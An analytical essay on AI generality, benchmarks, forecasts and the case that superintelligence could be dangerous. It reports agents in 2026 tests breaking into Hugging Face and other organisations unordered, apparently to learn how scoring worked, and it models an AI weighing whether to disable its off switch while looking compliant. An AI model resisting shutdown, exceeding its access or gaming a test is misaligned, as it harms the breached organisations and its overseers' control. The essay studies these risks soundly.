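Even the lower figure seriously undermines the claim that these systems fail whenever a task is unfamiliar, because the games in the private test set deliberately differ from the public examples. Astra developed a compact shorthand for each game's objects, rules and plans, and in the adapter it needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI, but found that once a model has grasped how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

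Astra still costs far more than human players. Its 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. A developer could raise its score by training on thousands of lookalike games, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls domain-specific overfitting, and an outside tester would have trouble proving it. The foundation regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. For the same reason, the result is little evidence for or against LeCun's objection, which concerns the physical world.

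### Strong at mathematics, weaker at finishing the job

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of advanced mathematics problems. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on it, and Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. A sceptic can easily accept this result, because mathematics has a large literature and checkable answers, and so meets both of the ARC Prize Foundation's conditions for automation.

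OSWorld 2.0, a test of whether AI agents can carry out tasks on a computer as an office worker would, gives a less flattering picture. At its launch in 2026 the full-completion score was 20.6%. Ordinary computer work is in some ways harder for these systems than research mathematics, partly because small errors add up. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a task has twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others. It will finish the whole task

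0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19,

or 19% of the time. An employer would be right to call that agent unreliable. But if its success rate per step rose to 98%, it would finish about two-thirds of its tasks. A poor completion score can therefore come from a system that is close to being useful, and it can improve abruptly.

Judgement is harder to test because there is no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the original authors read the agents' papers and rejected both. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol led to much the same outcome.

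The study's sample was only two papers, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may judge other answers harshly. Neither model was Astra. Even so, the study tests what sceptics mean by judgement more closely than any game or mathematics problem does. The agents could do each part of the work, but the people who knew the subject best didn't think the work as a whole was good enough.

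AI systems have improved at some physical tasks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. But a production line is far more orderly than most homes, and a 4% failure rate would be high for a robot caring for an elderly person. The result shows that AI can now do some useful manual work, which is well short of general physical skill.

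### Why scores mislead

A benchmark score can overstate a model's generality if its training data included the test or similar questions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the two earlier versions of its benchmark, which represent colours by numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. This kind of training can raise scores even if the model hasn't memorised any answers, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them and train on the correct solutions until little in the real test is new. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or switching to similar ones to see whether the score drops.

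Broken questions usually lower scores. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses a point for a correct answer, and the best models lose the most because they are right most often. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Not all of these errors would change a score, but any ceiling in the old results would have partly reflected flaws in the test, not just the limits of the models' ability.

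A harness can make a model seem less capable than it is, or more. The Standard harness understates what Astra can do with a better memory. Other harnesses can raise a model's score by supplying human intelligence. In the foundation's early trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a specially engineered one, but it scored 0.0% on another game either way. The harness's builder had in effect supplied a strategy that suited the first game. To show how much such help can raise scores, the foundation put as much human knowledge as it could into a harness of its own. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3% on the public games, against 5.2% for OpenClaw, a harness adapted to the games that gave the model memory and let it run code.

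Some popular rankings measure which answers people prefer, not how well a model copes with unfamiliar problems. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. According to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude Opus 4.6 was still seventh overall in late November, within the margin of error of Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models handle unfamiliar problems.

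### From "not general" to "low priority"

Current systems are clearly more general than the critics initially assume, but they clearly fall short of both definitions of AGI. Even if a sceptic is right about every gap, the gaps would justify giving superintelligence a low priority only if they will last for a long time and an AI needs to be general before it can do grave harm.

Some gaps in AI capability close within months, as happened on ARC-AGI-3, and others last through several generations of models. GPT-5, released about two years after GPT-4, scored 30 points higher on the Hendrycks scale. At that pace a model would reach 100% in 2028, but the gains were uneven. The score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from zero to seven points out of ten, while the scores for memory storage, retrieval and speed didn't change. Nobody has a good way to predict which gaps will last.

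A workaround can also make a gap in ability stop mattering before the gap closes. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use a strength to cover for a weakness, such as giving a model an entire codebase each time because it cannot remember the code from last time. They consider these workarounds brittle and expensive, and doubt they will be enough for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. They may well be right, but the Provider Adapter is a workaround of this kind, and it was enough to raise Astra from 62.7% to 99.9%.

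The assumption that harm requires generality is even weaker, because a savant in Schneider's sense could be dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should stop asking whether AI has reached AGI and base policy on three specific capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research.

Cyberattacks require the least generality. An attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed. Operators of power grids and water systems often leave known flaws unrepaired for years, because the equipment can't stop running or its maker has gone out of business. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI restricts to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Defenders also benefit from finding such flaws, but a browser that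 updates itself every few weeks is much easier to protect than an old pumping station.

In virology, a person can supply whatever the AI lacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had the intent, money and people to carry out an attack, but limited expertise. An AI that provided expertise would not need long-term memory or any sense of purpose. Some systems without safeguards already outscore experts on written virology tests, but these scores are weak evidence of whether a novice could make a pathogen in a laboratory. Testing that requires trials with real people.

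*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Marcus and others, lists "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" among the types of system that could arrive before AGI. One can therefore share Marcus's view that current models are not AGI and still think some of them need urgent attention.

The sceptics' inference holds up better for dangers that come from an AI acting alone. To stay out of human control for months, a system would have to remember what it had learned, obtain money and computers, and recover from its own mistakes without help. A model that scores zero for storing memories, or fails to finish four out of five office tasks, is badly equipped to do this. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a reason not to take this argument too far, because agents without durable learning still carried out a serious intrusion that nobody had ordered. But OpenAI was able to stop them, and a short intrusion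 demands much less than independent survival.

Automated AI research falls in between. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine one AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed, copied ten thousand times. Even if the copies together made progress only ten times as fast as people do, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Such a system would need to know which ideas are worth pursuing, though not how to drive a car or comfort a child. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study fell short in this kind of research judgement. It is therefore the gap to watch most closely, since a system that acquired it could help to close the others.

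## Could superintelligence arrive within ten years?

Nobody knows when AI systems will acquire research judgement or the other abilities they lack, but researchers can measure how fast the systems have been improving. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete.

### How METR measures progress

For most of 2026, METR tested AI agents on a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, using the method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each length. The agent's time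 horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

The horizon grew from half a minute to at least two working days in under four years. The figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except the last, which comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

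| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The estimated speed of this growth depends on the starting year. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. The previous version of METR's task suite had given 109 days for the period since 2024. In March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

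The latest values on the old suite are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. A test can measure a model's ability precisely only if it contains enough tasks that the model fails, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

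In November, METR reported on a harder suite of longer, more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

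Half the time is a low standard for most jobs. In METR's model, the horizon at a success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success the term in brackets is ¼. If β is 1, a 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore means an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is the figure that the technologist Ramez Naam gives for Mythos Preview (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about ten minutes. METR doesn't report that figure, because measuring it would take many more short tasks.

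Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for the gap between these horizons, which is that the risk of a fatal mistake adds up over a longer task, as in the twenty-step office example. METR's data on GPT-5 suggest that this is only part of the explanation. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and failed on every attempt at another third, where more attempts are unlikely to help.

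### What the trends predict

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from benchmark scores, is a broader measure. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, o1 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and more recently put the rate at 14 points a year. The podcaster Rob Wiblin describes a larger acceleration, of two to three times, but acknowledges that other analyses of the data show a smaller one (Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

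Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure. The agreement is only modest support, because both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. The index can reveal a slowdown, and has shown none so far, but it can't measure the remaining distance to human level because no score marks that level.

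A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings,

which is about 14 months at four months per doubling and 24 months at seven. Counting from March 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks between spring 2027 and spring 2028. Starting instead from a working week in November 2026, with METR's latest doubling time, gives the middle of 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is another 3.6 doublings away. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes similar projections and warns that they show what happens if the trend continues, and that their error bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

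None of these dates marks the arrival of superintelligence. A machine that completed half the month-long software projects it attempted would be very useful, but it might still be poor at running a school or negotiating a treaty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential growth, though the lengths of the horizons differed widely. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon was a thousandth of software's would be about ten doublings behind, which is a little over three years if horizons double every four months and nearly six years if they double every seven.

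METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none of them involves other agents and very few penalize mistakes. The people METR times are new to each task, and Wiblin thinks somebody who knew the software well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. Witkin goes too far, though, in concluding that the graph offers almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten our existence. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critical reanalysis of METR's data, still finds that the time a task takes people is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI. The graph therefore measures real progress at software tasks, but we need separate evidence that the progress carries over to other work.

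METR's November tests suggest that AI models are still weak at some tasks that lack the exact feedback that helps them learn programming. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

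### If AI speeds up AI research

Extending the trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, would break that assumption. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a decade of progress in a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI to achieve this, and he predicts in *Situational Awareness* (*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*) that it would quickly take AI from human level to far beyond it.

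Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that a better brain alone can't keep producing better brains, because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He also pointed out that science is already a self-improving system, since it produces tools that make science more productive. This hasn't led to runaway progress, because each discovery tends to be harder than the last and scientists have needed ever more people and money to keep up a steady pace. The comparison with science is harder to answer than the point about bodies and culture, which applies less to research that takes place inside computers.

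Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the comparison into a model that they can test. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms, but further improvements also get harder to find. The acceleration sustains itself if

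(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort spent on it have both roughly tripled each year. Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. For capability they use Epoch's index, which rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The condition becomes

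1 × r × 6.5 > 1,

so each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. From what engineers report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9% since the launch of coding agents, which gives a product of about 0.6.

Suppose better algorithms triple efficiency. The index then rises by about seven points, and AI's help makes research a little under twice as productive. But tripling efficiency again in the same time takes three times as much research effort, so progress slows unless more people and computers make up the difference.

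From a very rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", but also find that the gain per point has been rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop could also weaken as it runs. Researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A thousand brilliant AI researchers would still have to wait for those experiments to finish. More chips would help, but Wiblin says the number of machines that print them grows by only about 20% a year. AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in training, and AI cuts the amount one of them uses to almost nothing. Training becomes about twice as efficient,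 but further gains depend on improving the other process.

Even a sustained acceleration might not lead to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter elsewhere, and in their model the narrow ones can accelerate without the broad ones. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that this might happen because getting good at most things takes practice, and AI companies lack the data for it, which in most cases do not exist. This argument seems strong for politics, where there are few chances to practise and people disagree about how to measure success. It is much weaker for breaking into computers, which an AI can practise continually on copies of real software.

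### What is happening inside the companies

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its software. The share was under 5% before the release of the coding agent Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although the company used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. An OpenAI chart discussed in Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a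 day in late August.

These figures show that researchers use AI a great deal, but not how much faster the research goes. A company can produce far more code without producing many more good ideas. The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months.

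Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out METR's large caveats to the result. METR considers any figure from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, has little confidence in its view of the bottlenecks, and thinks that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to take much of the result on trust. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

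A doubling in speed is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' result. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows mathematically that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that a self-amplifying phase can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. The doubling at Anthropic therefore doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion has begun, but it makes it harder to argue that AI contributes nothing important to AI research. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

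Naam's main objection concerns everyday research. Using data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's work with AI, he estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from the capabilities index give time horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected.

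Some of the gap comes from how performance is measured. A researcher who knows a project well works faster than METR's newcomers, so the same task counts as shorter. Impossible requests also make an 80% threshold harder to reach. If one request in ten were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, and the gap remains. Researchers may also give models harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

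A constant 33-fold gap would amount to only five doublings, or about 20 months at the recent pace. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening. Four months of data from one company can't establish that, but if the gap keeps widening, dates based on METR's benchmark will be years too early for real research.

One of METR's own tests supports him. Skilled volunteers had already sped up a program for training a small language model 33-fold, in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to speed it up further, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The test was hard because the code was already heavily optimised, but a system about to outperform human researchers would have to pass tests like it.

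### The forecasts and their definitions

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are predicting different events. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the scenario's main assumption is that strong coding agents will mature into research agents. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts.

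Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, asks about two milestones. Its "weakly general" AI has to pass a set of tests that mostly involve language and games. Its "first general AI system" must also physically assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute set a higher bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asking when AI would be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

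| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, which the typical expert gave an 80% chance. On that condition, the typical expert gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. If one person gave both answers, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

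None of these forecasters has a long record on this question, and both optimists and sceptics have been wrong. *AI 2027* projected that by late 2026 AI would do software tasks that take people months, while METR's latest measurement is tasks that take about a week. Vernor Vinge's 30-year forecast expired in 2023 without coming true. On the other side, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, projected that AI would manage month-long software tasks within five years, and the present trend would get there in two or three. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" that would take another decade to make work. Two months later, as Wiblin recounts, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

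Even well-informed people underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Zvi thinks METR's estimate for Anthropic puts the world several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If so, that scenario overestimated how fast the length of tasks AI can complete would grow and underestimated how fast research would accelerate. The Forecasting Research Institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

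### How much weight "near-term" can bear

A median date of 2050 may sound like a reason to wait, but it leaves a substantial chance of an earlier arrival. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is constant and, if AGI comes this century, there is an even chance that it comes by 2050. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.5^(10/24)) ≈ 0.20.

The yearly chance surely varies, so 20% only illustrates what the institute's typical expert might believe. Metaculus's median date of October 2032 implies a chance above 50% by 2036, but a system could meet Metaculus's definition without meeting the institute's.

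Superintelligence requires a further step beyond AGI, and the dispute over feedback loops and practice data is about how long that step would take. If superintelligence has an even chance of following AGI before 2036, the 20% chance of AGI implies a 10% chance of superintelligence, and a 60% chance implies 30%. A sceptic who thinks broad abilities will lag far behind narrow ones could reasonably go lower, perhaps to 5%. But anyone who treats the chance as negligible would need to be much more confident than the institute's experts, who the institute thinks are underestimating progress.

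Etzioni may be right that superintelligence is "very far away", but the evidence doesn't support plans that treat this as certain, or plans that depend on superintelligence arriving in 2027 or 2028. Calling it "near-term" is fair if that means it has perhaps a 5% to 30% chance of arriving within ten years. Whether a chance of that size deserves urgent effort depends on what such a system would do.

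## Would a superintelligence be dangerous in itself?

A superintelligence would not be dangerous simply because it was more intelligent than people. A surgeon knows far more medicine than her patients, and they benefit from it. People who argue that superintelligence is dangerous also have to show that it might pursue the wrong aims, that it could act on those aims, and that nobody could correct it in time.

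### From a badly stated aim to loss of control

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument step by step. The argument begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat. AI developers have a further problem, because they mostly don't write down a system's aims. They reward it in training for results that score well, and it may learn to pursue something that only happened to accompany high scores, like the agent that circled for points in the racing game.

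Some intermediate aims are useful whatever the final aim is. An AI can't finish its task if someone switches it off or gives it a different task, while money, computers and better reasoning help with almost anything. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Suppose that finishing its task is worth 1 to an AI, that being switched off first is worth 0, and that its operators have a 10% chance of switching it off. Leaving the off switch alone is then worth 0.9. Suppose also that an attempt to disable the switch works with probability s, and that a failed attempt gets the AI switched off for certain. The attempt is worth s, so it pays only if

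s > 0.9.

This holds even if the AI doesn't fear death. If it has only an even chance of getting away with tampering with its off switch, it will leave the switch alone and look just like an AI that doesn't mind being switched off. Developers would therefore learn little from the good behaviour of weak systems about what a stronger system with the same aims would do.

The last step is that a system much better than people at planning, persuasion and finding flaws in software could push s close to 1. Swoboda and colleagues include Good's intelligence explosion in the argument, but it isn't strictly necessary. An AI that overtook people gradually would have the same reasons to resist correction, though its developers would have more time and more small failures to learn from.

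The claim that most aims reward self-preservation holds mainly for systems that plan over long periods to bring something about. An AI that only answers the question in front of it has nothing to protect, and one whose task ends in an hour has little reason to acquire more computers. But companies are trying to build systems that plan over long periods, because customers want agents that can work for weeks without help. A developer might try to remove an AI's reason to resist being switched off by making that outcome worth exactly as much to it as finishing its task. But if the value is slightly too low, the AI again has a reason to resist, and if it is slightly too high, the AI has a reason to get itself switched off.

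### Would a real intelligence know better?

In a 2019 article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that this kind of machine makes no sense. She takes an example from Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, who imagines a superintelligent climate control system that decides to restore carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of the human population. By Bostrom's definition, this machine would have better general wisdom and social skills than any person, yet it would lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted humans eliminated.

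Mitchell thinks intelligence can't be neatly separated from a mind's other qualities. In people, emotions, values and a sense of self are closely tied to the ability to reason, and she expects the same of any machine with general intelligence. She thinks its aims would develop along with its other qualities as it lived in human society, and that its common sense and social judgement would temper how it pursued them. She admits she can't prove this.

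She was right to doubt that an intelligent machine would misunderstand people so badly. Language models learn from human writing, and a current chatbot can recognize without being told that a climate plan shouldn't kill everyone. But understanding an aim is different from sharing it. A fraudster uses his understanding of what a pensioner wants to win her trust and empty her savings account. Similarly, a machine could understand exactly what its developers meant and still pursue something else that its training had rewarded. Its understanding would make it more dangerous, because it could show them what they expected to see.

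Mitchell's claim that values develop together with intelligence is harder to answer. It fits most people, but not Stalin, who grew up in human society, judged other people shrewdly and shared a biology with his victims. No AI shares that biology, but one trained on human writing may still absorb some human values along with the facts. How much it absorbs is an empirical question, and AI systems provided some evidence in 2026.

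### What AI agents did in 2026

METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed US government sites.

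Nobody had asked for the break-ins. If METR is right about Hugging Face, the agents broke in because access to somebody else's computers looked useful for a test they had to do, which is what instrumental convergence predicts. The incidents also count against a hopeful reading of Mitchell, because these models broke in despite having learned from a vast amount of human writing, including plenty about burglary.

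But developers had set most of these agents to attack computers. The agents did the kind of work they were assigned, but in the wrong place, which is less alarming than if they had started hacking while doing a company's accounts. METR also had to infer the agents' motives from their behaviour and written reasoning, which may not reveal why they acted.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the summer, concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The incidents show progress on gaining access. They also provide some evidence about oversight, because OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents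 were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July. They provide little evidence about whether systems can plan over months or resist shutdown.

More testing may not settle whether a superintelligence would be dangerous in itself. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that models may behave differently when tested, and that experts disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control.

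### Just one more actor?

Even a superintelligence with terrible aims would need some means of carrying them out. Etzioni said the worry is the virus, and *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) puts that view in mathematical form. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes a "central system", which makes decisions, from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world. Peripheral systems include nuclear arsenals, biotechnology, power grids and words. A central system without any peripheral systems is like a fully paralysed patient and can't hurt anyone.

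Sotos argues that the danger of an intelligence depends on the systems it controls. His example is Stalin, who wasn't superintelligent but used the Soviet security apparatus to kill a million people in two years, and could not have done so in Switzerland. People already control the dangerous systems, so Sotos concludes that a superintelligence would merely join the list of those able to end civilisation.

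Suppose there are N people on that list, acting independently, and each has a probability P of ending civilisation in any given year. Civilisation then survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ny). Setting this equal to one half gives its median lifespan,

L = ln 0.5 / (N ln(1 − P)).

If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, L is 231 years. One more actor with the same P shortens it by

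ΔL = ln 0.5 / (N(N + 1) ln(1 − P)),

which comes to 28 days. With 30,000 biologists the median lifespan is 23 years, and one more actor takes off less than seven hours.

The loss shrinks with the square of N. If ten times as many people can end civilisation, a newcomer makes up a tenth as much of the danger. Civilisation also has only a tenth as long to live before the newcomer is added, so the time lost to the newcomer is a hundredth as long.

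The squared effect depends on measuring the harm in years of lifespan. If the harm is measured as probability, a newcomer adds about P to the yearly risk however many people are already on the list, provided the total risk is small. Sotos's measure also makes each of the 3,000 biologists look unimportant, because removing any one of them would extend civilisation's lifespan by only 28 days, even though together they limit it to 231 years.

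His conclusion also depends on how dangerous the AI is. Sotos considers an AI with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, which makes it equivalent to 50,000 of his biologists. His model then gives these results:

| People able to end civilisation | Median lifespan without an AI | Loss from one more actor like them | Median lifespan with an AI at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69,000 years | 6,300 years | 13.5 years |
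| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 12.8 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | under 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3.0 years |

With 3,000 biologists, an AI this dangerous shortens civilisation's median lifespan by 218 years, not 28 days. Sotos gives a similar example with people. If each of the world's 2,755 billionaires and billionaire families had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, its median lifespan would be 251 years. If just one of them instead had a 15% chance, it would be 4.2 years. In his own model, then, a single very dangerous actor can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

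Sotos replies that 50,000 people able to end civilisation are a nearer and more likely threat than software that wants to kill everyone. He suggests there may already be 180,000, the number of people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. But if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, it would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting the eleven years since 2015. Its survival suggests that far fewer people have the ability, or that they are much less likely to use it. Either way, an AI would matter more than he thinks.

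Sotos also describes a ceiling effect. If people have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, an AI can add at most one percentage point. That is correct, but it makes superintelligence unimportant only if people are almost certain to destroy civilisation anyway. If people reduced that chance to 10%, an AI could add up to 90 percentage points.

A superintelligence would also behave quite differently from an extra biologist. Police can arrest a biologist, and her own plague might kill her. A superintelligence could run in thousands of copies, use several peripheral systems at once and react when survivors began to recover. Sotos's own list of threats includes new inventions, which only a superintelligence could produce.

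His practical advice doesn't depend on the formula. Making weapons and laboratories harder to misuse would protect people from one another and also leave a hostile AI with fewer tools. He is most worried about "savant" software that helps more people create a plague. In his model, doubling the number of people able to do so from 3,000 to 6,000 cuts civilisation's median lifespan by 115 years. Researchers can test whether software is having that sort of effect.

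### From capability to power

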